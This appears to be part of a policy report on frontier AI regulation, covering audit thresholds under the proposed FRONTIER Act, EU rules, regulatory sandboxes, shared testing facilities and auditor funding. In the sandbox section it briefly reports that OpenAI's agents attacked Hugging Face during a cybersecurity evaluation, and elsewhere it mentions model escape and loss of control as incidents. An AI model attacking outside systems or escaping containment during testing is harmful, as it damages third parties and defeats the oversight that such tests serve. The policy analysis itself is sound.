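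The spending condition keeps audit costs small relative to a developer's AI spending. A developer can't become "large" without spending an average of about $333 million a year on AI, so a $1.3 million audit would cost at most 0.4% of that. A "very large" developer spends at least $3.3 billion a year. If its IVO did the equivalent of two mid-priced AAL-2 audits a year, at $6.1 million each, they would also cost less than 0.4% of its spending. The well-funded entrant in the earlier cost estimates, with a $500 million annual budget, would need the compliance audit once its sales passed $50 million. The small developer with a $20 million budget would never need one.

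The 36-month period does not require a company to exceed the $50 million line three years in a row. A developer with no revenue for two years and $60 million in the third exceeds it immediately. This is better for safety, because one year of fast growth is enough to bring a new developer under the rule, but it does little to soften the sudden increase in duties.

A developer must publish a framework and hire an auditor within 90 days of becoming "large" or within a year of the law's enactment, whichever is later. Because the two deadlines fall on the same day, the first auditor might have to check whether a company had followed a framework that was only days old. A better phase-in would require the framework first and the audit 6 to 12 months later. The auditor would then have a record of how the company applied the framework, and the company could spread the cost over two budgets.

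The sponsors phased in the IVO assessments more carefully. No developer needs one until a year after the Commerce Department first licenses an IVO with room for a client. This should prevent the worst of the shortage that Europe had when it tightened its medical device rules. But a single IVO with room for one client starts that year for every "very large" developer.

### Four developers, two of them without an audit

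The four companies below are invented. Each has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, an incumbent | $40 billion | $60 billion | Very large | Compliance audit and adequacy assessment |
| Birch, a growing entrant | $300 million | $1.5 billion | Large | Compliance audit |
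| Cedar, a research lab | None | $12 billion | Frontier developer | None |
| Dogwood, a low-cost developer | $2 billion | $800 million | Frontier developer | None |

Cedar has spent $2 billion more than the top tier requires, but it has no revenue. Both upper tiers require a developer to meet both conditions, so Cedar falls into the lowest tier and doesn't need a framework or an auditor. It also doesn't have to publish a model report while only its own staff use its model, because that duty starts when a developer makes a model available to others.

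Cedar would still have to report incidents such as the theft of its model's weights or a loss of control over the model. The Secretary of Commerce could also order it to stop developing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But the Secretary might learn of the danger too late, because only developers in the upper tiers must send the department regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

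Cedar could also release its model without leaving the lowest tier, because its revenue would still be zero even if it gave the model away to a hundred million people. Its model report would have to include the results of any risk assessment done under its safety framework, but Cedar has no framework, so it might have no results to report.

If Cedar started selling access and earned $200 million a month, it would become a "large" developer after the first month. Its revenue would not pass $5 billion until the 26th month, and it would then have another 90 days to hire an IVO. A company that had spent more than $12 billion could therefore legally go without an adequacy assessment for about 29 months after its first sale.

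Dogwood, by contrast, has plenty of customers but spends too little on building its models to reach the spending threshold, so the federal bill does not require it to be audited. Illinois would require an audit if Dogwood's revenue exceeded $500 million in the last calendar year.

The bill's definition of "affiliate" may leave another gap. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary" but doesn't mention direct control, so read literally, it might leave out a subsidiary that a parent company owns directly. This looks like a drafting mistake. A court might read the clause more broadly, but the mistake would be easy to fix before the bill becomes law.

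### Should one condition be enough?

King wants Congress to treat a developer as "very large" if it meets either the revenue condition or the spending condition. Cedar would then need an IVO. But King proposes this change only for the top tier. A lab that had spent $9 billion and earned nothing would still be in the lowest tier, so the "large" tier needs a similar correction.

If meeting either condition were enough, the rules could also cover companies that pose little danger. The revenue figure covers everything a company sells, so a bank with $50 billion in revenue that trained one frontier model for its own use would need an adequacy assessment every six months, even if it had spent only $200 million on AI. In the "large" tier, any frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue over three years would need an audit, which could hurt entrants with modest budgets.

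A simpler rule would drop the revenue condition and keep the spending condition. A company that has spent $10 billion on AI can afford an assessment whether or not it has customers. The rule would still exempt the bank, entrants with small budgets, and Dogwood. Exempting Dogwood is a serious weakness if its cheap model is dangerous.

King's second criticism concerns the compute threshold. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but never lower it, even though most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 did not exceed it. The bill also tells officials to set the thresholds to cover the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. Officials could find that this requires a lower threshold and have no power to set one.

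King would let the threshold rise or fall. He would also count a model as a frontier model if it scored high enough on tests that the Commerce Department chose. This would bring efficient models under the law, but their developers' tiers would still depend on money. Dogwood is already a frontier developer, so the test would change nothing for it. To get a dangerous model from a low-cost developer audited, Congress would have to make the test results trigger an audit directly.

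There is a reasonable case for the bill's present wording. Few organizations can judge whether a frontier developer's safeguards are adequate, and requiring audits only above both a revenue and a spending threshold directs those organizations to companies whose models many people already use. Because the thresholds can only rise, officials can't lower them to cover a startup without a new law, which gives the startup and its investors some certainty. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), says the bill recognizes that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

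The argument about users is weak for a bill about catastrophes, because a lab's model can escape or be stolen before it has any customers. The argument about certainty is stronger, but Congress could address much of it by requiring long notice before a threshold falls. The bill already requires at least 180 days' notice before an increase takes effect.

The accounting profession has raised a different objection. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. Such records would be especially useful for a growing company. If every frontier developer had to record its test results and release decisions from the start, the burden would be small, and the first auditor would not have to reconstruct events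 from years earlier.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes how Obernolte and Trahan cut the bill down from an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which also covered areas such as workforce development and AI literacy. Some critics of that draft welcomed the new version. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted by King, had called the draft "net-negative as written" but called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

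The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no further action. In August one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a September committee session to amend the bill. After the attack on Hugging Face, he wanted to add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). But *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the chair of the House energy committee said in September that the bill would not advance.

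On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated bill and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Faisal writes that the new version would require outside evaluations of frontier developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue. Faisal's article relies partly on other news reports, and the final text may differ. If revenue alone decides who needs an evaluation, Cedar will still be exempt. The revenue threshold would also be three times as high as in the July bill for a company with steady sales, because the July bill counts revenue over three years.

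The July bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses. Faisal expects the new committee chairs to be more favorable to AI oversight, though any bill would still need President Trump's signature.

### Less paperwork for small companies in Europe

The EU reduces a small company's paperwork but leaves its main safety duties in place. Developers can voluntarily follow its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act requires reporting commitments in such codes to reflect differences in size and capacity. The code therefore lets small and medium-sized companies and "small mid-caps", the next size up, comply in simpler ways, and they may be exempt from some reporting commitments.

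A small provider that signs the code's safety chapter must still assess and reduce the systemic risks of its model. The code normally calls for independent outsiders to help evaluate the model, with two exceptions. The first applies if the provider searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator, which could spare an entrant a long wait if evaluators are scarce. The second applies if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second exception favors incumbents, because a provider needs detailed knowledge of the earlier model, which it has for its own models but rarely for a rival's.

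Under the EU's general definition, a small or medium-sized company has fewer than 250 employees and either annual sales of no more than €50 million or total assets of no more than €43 million. If Cedar had 200 employees and no ties to a larger company, it would qualify despite having spent $12 billion. Like the FRONTIER Act's revenue test, the EU definition can therefore miss a developer with high spending and low revenue. This would do less harm in Europe, because Cedar would get relief from some reporting duties but would still have to evaluate any model it put on the market.

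The European approach costs entrants more than the American one does. The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower, so it covers many more models, and even small companies must carry out expensive evaluations. The FRONTIER Act spares developers in its lowest tier almost all of that expense, but it also lets them skip the safety work.

### One audit for several authorities

Only Illinois has passed an audit mandate so far, but if other states followed with different rules, a developer that operates in several of them could face a separate audit in each. If five states each required their own AAL-1 audit at the middle price of $1.3 million, the developer would pay $6.5 million a year. If the states accepted a single audit, and each asked for a short supplement costing $50,000, it would pay $1.55 million.

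| Annual spending | Five separate audits | One audit with five supplements |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 33% | 8% |
| $500 million | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| $20 billion | 0.03% | 0.01% |

Avoiding separate audits helps the smallest developers most because each audit adds a fixed cost. A small company may also have only one or two people who can answer the auditors' questions.

Medical device regulators already share audits. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, an approved auditor examines a manufacturer's quality system once for the authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. Each authority decides how to use the report. The FDA accepts it in place of a routine inspection but can still inspect a factory when it suspects a problem. The program doesn't cover the FDA's decision to approve a new high-risk device, so authorities can share evidence about a company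 without agreeing on every product.

States could do the same for AI audits. They would need to agree on what the main report must contain, who is qualified to write it and how recent it must be. California, New York and Illinois have made this easier by using the same thresholds for large developers. Illinois has also said it will accept compliance with federal rules that include an equivalent audit.

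The FRONTIER Act would instead prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the redacted federal audit reports and sue developers that broke the federal law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the preemption clause. The bill doesn't specify whether "new" covers duties that a state created before the federal law, so courts might have to decide.

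One national rule would spare developers duplicate work, but it could also remove a state audit without replacing it. If the clause overrides Illinois's law, Dogwood will have no audit, because it falls below the federal spending line. Congress could avoid this by overriding a state's audit requirement only for developers that undergo the federal audit, which would leave states free to examine the others. According to King, more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the earlier draft's broader limits on state law.

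Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the midterm elections could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state AI laws. If that is right, an agreement among states to accept one another's audits would be useful whether or not Congress acts.

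## Can regulatory sandboxes help new developers without lowering safety?

Staged duties and shared audits make compliance cheaper, but they don't help a new developer work out what the rules require. A regulatory sandbox can, by letting a company try a product under a regulator's supervision, with guidance or temporary relief from some rules. The United Kingdom's financial sandbox probably helped young firms raise money, although researchers disagree about how much of their success came from the sandbox. Frontier AI developers could benefit from guidance and supervised testing, but relief from safety rules would be much riskier because a dangerous model can do harm far outside the test.

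### From application to exit

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first regulatory sandbox in 2015. By 2021 there were 73 of them in 57 countries, according to Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*. A company goes through the FCA's sandbox in four steps:

- **Application.** The company describes its product, how it will test it and how it will protect customers.
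- **Selection.** The FCA picks companies that offer something new, would benefit British consumers and need the regulator's help.
- **Testing.** The company gets a restricted license and tries the product on a limited number of customers for six months. A case officer helps it design the test and understand the rules.
- **Exit.** The company submits a final report. It then often applies for a permanent license.

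Other sandboxes follow similar steps but differ in what they offer.

| Kind | What the company gets | Do the usual rules apply? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Answers about what the rules require | Yes | The FDA's written answers to makers of medical devices |
| Supervised testing | A limited trial with a regulator watching | Mostly, though the regulator may apply them flexibly | The UK's financial sandbox; the EU's AI sandboxes |
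| Temporary waiver | Permission to do something the rules would otherwise prevent | Not the waived ones | Utah's AI pilots |

### What the UK's sandbox did for young firms

The FCA admitted 118 firms to its sandbox in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019. It chose firms that looked promising, so they might have raised more money than others even without the sandbox. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares firms that had already entered with firms that the FCA admitted later. Its sample included 56 firms after large companies and firms with incomplete data were removed.

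Entering the sandbox raised a firm's chance of getting new money in a given quarter by 3.1 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 6.1%. It also increased the amount raised by about 15%, or $700,000 for an average deal. The effect was largest in the first year and faded after about two. When Cornelli and colleagues compared 54 of the firms with 158 similar ones that never entered, they again found an increase of about 15%. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also found that entering the sandbox improved firms' survival and led to more patents.

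Small and young firms gained most from admission. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, which suggests that the case officers' advice helped. Admission also brought in more first-time and foreign investors, who would know little about a firm and might treat the FCA's decision to admit it as a sign of quality.

Comparing early and late entrants could still mislead, because a firm might apply just when it is ready to expand and would soon have raised money anyway. Cornelli and colleagues found no sign of faster fundraising before entry, but firms may have had plans to expand that investors hadn't yet acted on.

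Hellmann and colleagues found less benefit. Admitted firms did better than similar firms outside the sandbox, but no better than they had before entering. This suggests that the FCA was good at picking strong firms, but that the sandbox didn't improve their performance. The fundraising comparison had only 38 firms in each group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

Hellmann and colleagues did find a benefit for firms outside the sandbox. After one start-up entered, more start-ups appeared in the same industry and raised more money, probably because they could copy what the regulator had accepted. For example, one crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect to do the same. Some of these industries might have grown anyway, since sandbox firms were concentrated in industries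 already popular with start-ups. But if the effect is real, a regulator can help entrants it has no room to admit by publishing its decisions.

Neither study measured harm to customers, so they can't show whether the sandbox was safe.

### Europe's AI sandboxes

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up an AI sandbox or join another country's. In a sandbox, a company agrees on a plan with the regulator, tests its system for a limited time before selling it, and receives a report at the end. Small companies get priority and, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 58*, pay nothing except in unusual cases. Even a lab that had spent $12 billion, like the hypothetical Cedar, could get a free place if it had few enough employees.

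The Act's rules still apply inside the sandbox. But regulators can't fine a company for breaking them if it follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, according to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. The company must still compensate anyone its tests harm, and the regulator can stop the tests if they reveal a serious risk that nobody can reduce.

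Regulators and assessors must take the final sandbox report "positively into account" when they later check whether the product complies, but the report doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. Only officially recognized technical standards do, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. A company could therefore spend months in a sandbox and still face most of the usual checks, which gives it less reason to apply.

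The sandboxes are also late. The original deadline was August 2, 2026, but an amendment that year moved it to August 2, 2027. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had a sandbox running, with 12 AI systems in it. Five countries were building theirs, and 16 had announced no plans. Marcelin also warns that uneven resources could lead companies to choose the least demanding country. The European Commission proposed common principles for sandboxes in September 2026, but they would not be binding (Divissenko, 2026, *National Regulatory Sandboxes*).

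These sandboxes would do little for a frontier developer in any case, because they cover AI systems, meaning finished products such as a hiring tool, and have no specific provision for testing the general-purpose model underneath. The amended Act lets the EU's AI Office open a sandbox for certain systems it supervises directly, which would be the natural place to add model testing.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

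Utah goes further than Europe by waiving rules. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a state rule for one company for 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions, if the agency responsible for the rule agrees.

In October 2026 the state announced a pilot with Nolla Health, whose AI diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams and other treatments for the skin. It may not treat minors, pregnant patients or severe cases, and it may not prescribe pills. Oversight loosens in three stages, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*:

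| Stage | Who checks the prescriptions | What the company must show to reach this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two doctors approve every prescription before a pharmacy receives it | Outside clinicians have reviewed the plan |
| 2 | Doctors review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has issued them | Over hundreds of cases, doctors agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time, and it never missed a case it should have refused |
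| 3 | Auditors check at least 10% of prescriptions each month | Continued good results |

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a somewhat different schedule. A doctor approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients, reviews them after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Under either schedule, the company gains more freedom as it provides evidence. A serious injury or system failure puts every prescription back under a doctor's review.

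The waiver is narrow. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) keeps Nolla liable for harm to patients and bars it from using its terms of service to escape that liability. Nolla also can't suggest in advertisements that the state endorses its product, which limits how far it can present admission to the sandbox as a sign of approval.

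In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend an earlier pilot, in which an AI made by Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). An analysis in *JAMA Health Forum*, described in TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, found meaningful safeguards but little evidence from before the launch.

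Utah has tightened the Doctronic pilot by requiring 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total, before the AI qualifies for lighter review. The original rule was flawed because a good record with blood pressure pills is little evidence that the AI handles antidepressants safely.

Utah is also turning what it learned from its sandbox into general rules. In November 2026 it published a draft law that sorts medical AI by how much the system does before a clinician decides, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). If the draft passes, companies that were never in the sandbox will know what the state expects of them.

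### Why a waiver suits acne better than frontier AI

Utah's staged tests can't reliably detect rare errors. If an AI makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 prescriptions, there is a 61% chance that none will occur among 500 patients. That risk may be acceptable for acne cream, because a bad prescription harms one patient, a doctor can usually treat the reaction, and the state can end the pilot the same day.

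A frontier model could help someone cause a catastrophe the first time it fails. If the developer has released the weights, nobody can recall the copies. A developer that keeps the weights secret can cut off access, but it can't undo an attack. Utah's policy is to be less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would cause harm that is severe or hard to undo. By that standard, regulators should not waive testing, security or incident reporting for frontier models. They could safely waive some paperwork requirements, such as rules on the format of a report.

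The main federal proposal, Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, was introduced in September 2025. It would let AI developers get waivers from some federal regulations for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. No federal law requires a frontier audit yet, so the waivers wouldn't exempt anyone from one today. But if Congress passed both this bill and an audit mandate, it would need to exclude the audit from the waivers, or developers could use the sandbox to avoid it.

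### What a frontier sandbox could offer instead

A developer planning its first large training run could ask the regulator early on which dangers to test for and what evidence an auditor would accept. The FDA usually answers similar questions within 70 days, but an AI developer would need a reply in perhaps three or four weeks. The regulator should publish its answers with trade secrets removed. UK evidence suggests that early advice could help more entrants than the sandbox itself.

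**Supervised testing.** The regulator could let more people use a model in steps, as Utah does with prescriptions:

1. The developer's staff and outside testers use the model on isolated computers.
2. A few hundred vetted users try it while the developer records what they do.
3. The public uses it through the developer's servers.
4. The developer releases the weights, if it plans to.

The regulator and the developer would agree in advance on the results needed for each step. A developer can go back a step if something goes wrong, except after releasing the weights, so that last step needs the strictest tests. Those tests should include trying to remove the model's safeguards, since anyone who downloads the model can do the same. A developer that never releases weights would stop at step three.

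Step one also depends on the computers actually being isolated. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, so even supervised tests can cause harm. A small developer may be worse at containing a model than OpenAI was, so the regulator should check the test environment before any dangerous test begins.

An auditor could reuse sandbox results if independent testers produced them, the model hadn't changed in any important way and the tests were recent, say less than six months old. If this halved the auditor's fee and the computing bill in a mid-priced AAL-1 audit, the price would fall from $1.3 million to about $0.8 million, or from 6.5% to 4.1% of a small developer's $20 million budget. The auditor would still have to check the company's security and whether staff followed the safety framework, which the sandbox tests would not cover. Part of the saving would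 come from shifting costs to whoever paid for the sandbox.

Saving time could be worth more. If a law required an audit before release, testing the model during development might shorten a four-week wait to one week. A well-funded entrant with a $500 million annual budget would then spend about $29 million less before its first sale.

A frontier sandbox could also borrow Europe's protection from fines, which would give developers less reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities. A regulator could promise not to fine developers for problems they find and report during supervised testing, as long as they follow the plan. The regulator could still block a release, and developers would still be liable for any harm.

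### Few places, favored firms and large companies

Sandboxes are small. The FCA admitted about 25 firms at a time, and Utah's office lists only five companies in its clinical pilots. A frontier sandbox could work with fewer places than the FCA's, because few companies train frontier models. But if the sandbox were the only quick route to market, the regulator would choose which entrants could compete. Cornelli and colleagues note that SEC commissioner Hester Peirce warned in 2018 that regulators who run sandboxes could become gatekeepers and slow innovation. A developer outside the sandbox should therefore be able to take the same tests elsewhere and have them count toward its audit. The regulator should also give reasons when it turns a company away.

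Officials may also go easy on companies they have admitted, since a failure would reflect badly on their choice. One of the two officials who signed Utah's refusal to suspend the Doctronic pilot runs the office that set it up, though this doesn't prove the state was lenient, because doctors were still checking every renewal. A frontier sandbox would be more trustworthy if different people chose the companies, judged the test results and decided whether to stop a test. Nobody who advised a developer on its evidence should later audit that developer.

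Large firms will also want places in a frontier sandbox. Lloyds and HSBC both took part in the UK's sandbox. Incumbents should be admitted, because their models are usually the most capable and supervised testing would make those models safer. They should pay the full cost and wait behind developers that have never been audited. The regulator should also check a developer's spending before offering it a free place, so that Cedar pays for its own.

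## Can shared testing facilities and pooled funding lower the cost?

Auditors can reuse a good test on any number of models, whereas a sandbox can admit only a few developers. Auditors can also share software, computing power and secure rooms. Sharing saves money only if enough audits use the equipment. By a rough estimate, a $10 million facility would pay for itself after 5 AAL-2 audits or 25 AAL-1 audits. Pooled funding could help entrants more. If every developer paid into a fund in proportion to its spending, and the fund hired the auditors, a small developer would avoid most of an audit's fixed cost.

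### What auditors can build once

| | Build once | Repeat in every audit |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Tasks, scoring rules, and records of how long human experts take | Running the tests and finding the setup that brings out the model's full ability |
| Software | Programs that run tests, log the results and keep the model isolated | Connecting the developer's model |
| Computing power | A cluster that can run the largest open-weight models | Machine time |
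| Secure access | A guarded workspace, vetted staff, standard contracts | Connecting the company's internal systems |
| Reports | A template with standard headings and definitions | The findings |

Sharing a single test across audits can save a lot of money. Paying five experts to complete a 27-hour task costs about $13,500, or $675 per audit if 20 audits use the result.

Other work has to be done separately at each company. An auditor can't learn from interviews at one developer whether staff at another follow that company's safety framework. Auditors also need a different attack plan for each company's safeguards, since one company may filter every request with a second model while another vets its customers and watches for suspicious accounts. An Illinois audit without model testing would benefit mainly from a common report template.

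Eight organizations, including METR, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and it has since published its first common standard, AEF-1. Brundage cofounded AVERI, a nonprofit, to promote frontier audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and says he wants a more detailed one.

### What exists in late 2026

The UK has done the most to share its tools. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) released a free toolkit called Inspect in May 2024. Inspect runs multi-step tests on a model, scores the results and keeps detailed logs. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own software. METR built its cloud testing system on top of Inspect. AISI has also published a guide to the systems that support testing, such as those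 for isolating a model and controlling what researchers spend.

A new auditor can therefore start with free software, but someone has to maintain it. The nonprofit that manages Inspect Evals asked donors for $50,000 in 2025, because its contract with AISI covered the equivalent of only 1.2 full-time staff. According to Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, the team expected to have two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to fix bugs and review new tests on schedule. Some users didn't trust the tests and did their own checks, duplicating work that sharing was supposed to save. Donors provided the $50,000, which is less than 4% of the middle price of one AAL-1 audit.

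The United States has a smaller public testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

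CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At the middle cost estimates, $10 million would pay for seven AAL-1 audits or one AAL-2 audit. In November, the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

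CAISSI and the company Scale AI released their first joint benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that about 30 frontier models generally answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. The benchmark checks safeguards as well as knowledge, and models usually answered even when they had recognized that a question might be dangerous.

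According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), member companies hire outsiders variously to check their tests, run different tests or supply missing expertise. Few organizations can do this work, and their results are hard to compare without common technical standards. The forum adds that to repeat a company's test, an assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. Some tests also depend on infrastructure that the company can't securely share. A central facility would therefore reduce the work done at developers' offices but not eliminate it.

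### How many audits justify a $10 million facility?

Suppose a facility costs $10 million to build and run until it is out of date, and saves half the auditor's fee and four-fifths of the cost of secure access. At the middle estimates, it would save $0.4 million per AAL-1 audit and $2 million per AAL-2 audit. The table shows each audit's equal share of the $10 million, minus the savings.

| Audits using the facility | Facility cost per audit | AAL-1 audit ($1.3m without it) | AAL-2 audit ($6.1m without it) |
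|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2.0m | $2.9m | $6.1m |
| 20 | $0.5m | $1.4m | $4.6m |
| 50 | $0.2m | $1.1m | $4.3m |

With only five users, the facility would more than double the price of an AAL-1 audit. It would break even with fewer AAL-2 audits because they involve more of the work that it replaces. The assumption that it saves half the fee may be optimistic, since auditors spend much of their time on one company's records. If the savings were half as large, the facility would need 50 AAL-1 audits or 10 AAL-2 audits to break even.

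Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that the United States has five to ten frontier companies. If ten companies each had one audit a year, they would take five years to reach 50 audits. A secure room lasts that long, but tests become outdated sooner because the length of task that models can complete doubles every few months. If $4 million of the cost went to tests that lasted one year, each of the ten companies would pay $0.4 million for the tests alone, which would eliminate the saving on an AAL-1 audit.

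The facility makes more sense if it also runs cheap screening tests for smaller developers, which would spread the cost over more users.

### Reusing the audit of a base model

Many companies build on a base model that someone else trained, and they shouldn't all have to pay to test it from scratch. Reuse could work like this:

1. The base model's auditor records which version it tested, which safeguards were on, and what changes would make the results out of date.
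2. A company that builds on the model shows that it is using that version and lists its changes, such as extra training, new tools or different filters.
3. A second auditor tests whatever those changes could affect and examines the builder's own security and practices.
4. If the base model changes in an important way, the builder can't rely on the old report until an auditor has checked the change.

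The second step is easy for open-weight models, because a short code computed from the file reveals any alteration. It is harder when the builder reaches the model through the internet, because the provider can change the model without notice. Brundage and colleagues mention stampr-AI, an early tool that queries a model from outside and looks for changes in its "fingerprint".

Suppose 20 companies build on the same model. Separate AAL-1 audits would cost $26 million in total. One audit of the base model and 20 supplements at $0.3 million each would cost $7.3 million.

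A finding that a base model is dangerous carries over to versions built on it better than a finding that it is safe. If the base model can help someone attack a power grid, a builder should assume that its version can too. But if the base model refused every dangerous request, the builder's extra training may have removed the refusals, so the second auditor must test them again. The auditor must also test for dangerous skills that the extra training may have added.

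Builders also have a reason to wait for someone else to pay for the first audit. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) suggests a registry of approved open-weight models, which the government would test at public expense. A company that deployed one would have to attest that it had not fine-tuned the model to weaken its safeguards or increase its dangerous capabilities. That would help a startup that uses the model as it is, but one that retrains it might not know the effects of its changes and would still need a supplementary test.

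Companies that build on closed models often buy access from an incumbent that also competes with them. Reusing audit results would help only favored customers unless the incumbent had to give every customer the same audit report.

### What can go wrong when everyone shares

Developers can train models on published tests, deliberately or by accident, which may make the models look more capable or safer than they are. Scale AI keeps the DualChem data private for this reason. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST's platform also offers exclusive test data.

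When an auditor tests a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record the questions, so a private test may not stay secret after it is used. An auditor that had 600 questions and retired the 100 it used in each audit would run out after six audits. Auditors can run open-weight models on their own computers, which lets them reuse the same private questions for longer. To be fair to newcomers, the facility should publish practice questions and its scoring rules.

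A flaw in a shared test also affects every developer that uses it. Suppose each of 20 developers has a model with the same dangerous skill, and any test design has a 10% chance of missing that skill. If the auditors design their tests independently, they will miss the skill in about two of the 20 models. If they all use one design, there is a 10% chance that they will miss it in all 20.

Sharing tests can also spread errors. A member of AISI's staff says that CAISI based its version of Cybench, a test of hacking skill, on the one in Inspect Evals, so an error in the original could have affected both governments' results. Auditors should therefore use a common core of tests so that their results can be compared, and spend part of each audit on methods of their own.

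A central facility would also attract thieves. Developers often give CAISI models with weakened or missing safeguards, and a store of such models from several companies would be more valuable than any one company's. The facility can avoid keeping such a store if developers leave closed models on their own servers, where auditors can test them through a monitored connection, and if it deletes any copies after the tests. It would still have to protect the private tests and detailed results, which could show an attacker which models are useful for which crimes.

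### Four ways to pay

| Who pays the auditor | Who chooses the auditor | What a small developer pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audited company | The company | The full fixed cost | The auditor wants the company's business again |
| A fund that all developers pay into | The fund | A share based on its size, plus its own staff time | Large contributors may lobby for a smaller fund |
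| The government | The government | Its own staff time | The budget depends on politics |
| An insurer | The insurer | Probably the full cost, through its premium | The insurer loses money only on harm that it covers |

Illinois lets the audited company choose and pay its auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can turn audits into "rubber stamping", as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. An auditor may also go easy on a client without meaning to. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend a single payment model because there is little evidence about which works best.

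The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year experiment with industrial plants. Some plants hired their own auditors. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had someone repeat some of their measurements. The auditors hired by the plants often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and their plants then polluted less.

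The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the central fund contributed. But it suggests that a fund should choose the auditor as well as pay for the audit. If an AI developer could still pick its auditor, the auditor would need to please the developer to be hired again. A judgment about an AI model is also much harder to check than a pollution reading, so a fund would need experts to repeat part of the auditors' work.

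Insurers have a financial reason to measure risk accurately, but only up to the limit of the policy. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $500 million, and a catastrophe would cause $10 billion in harm. If an audit cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% a year, it would be worth $50 million a year to society but only $2.5 million to the insurer. The insurer would pay for a mid-priced AAL-1 audit but not an AAL-2 audit. It would also recover the cost through the developer's premium, so an entrant would be no better off. Some insurers want to exclude AI risks, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide whether to allow this.

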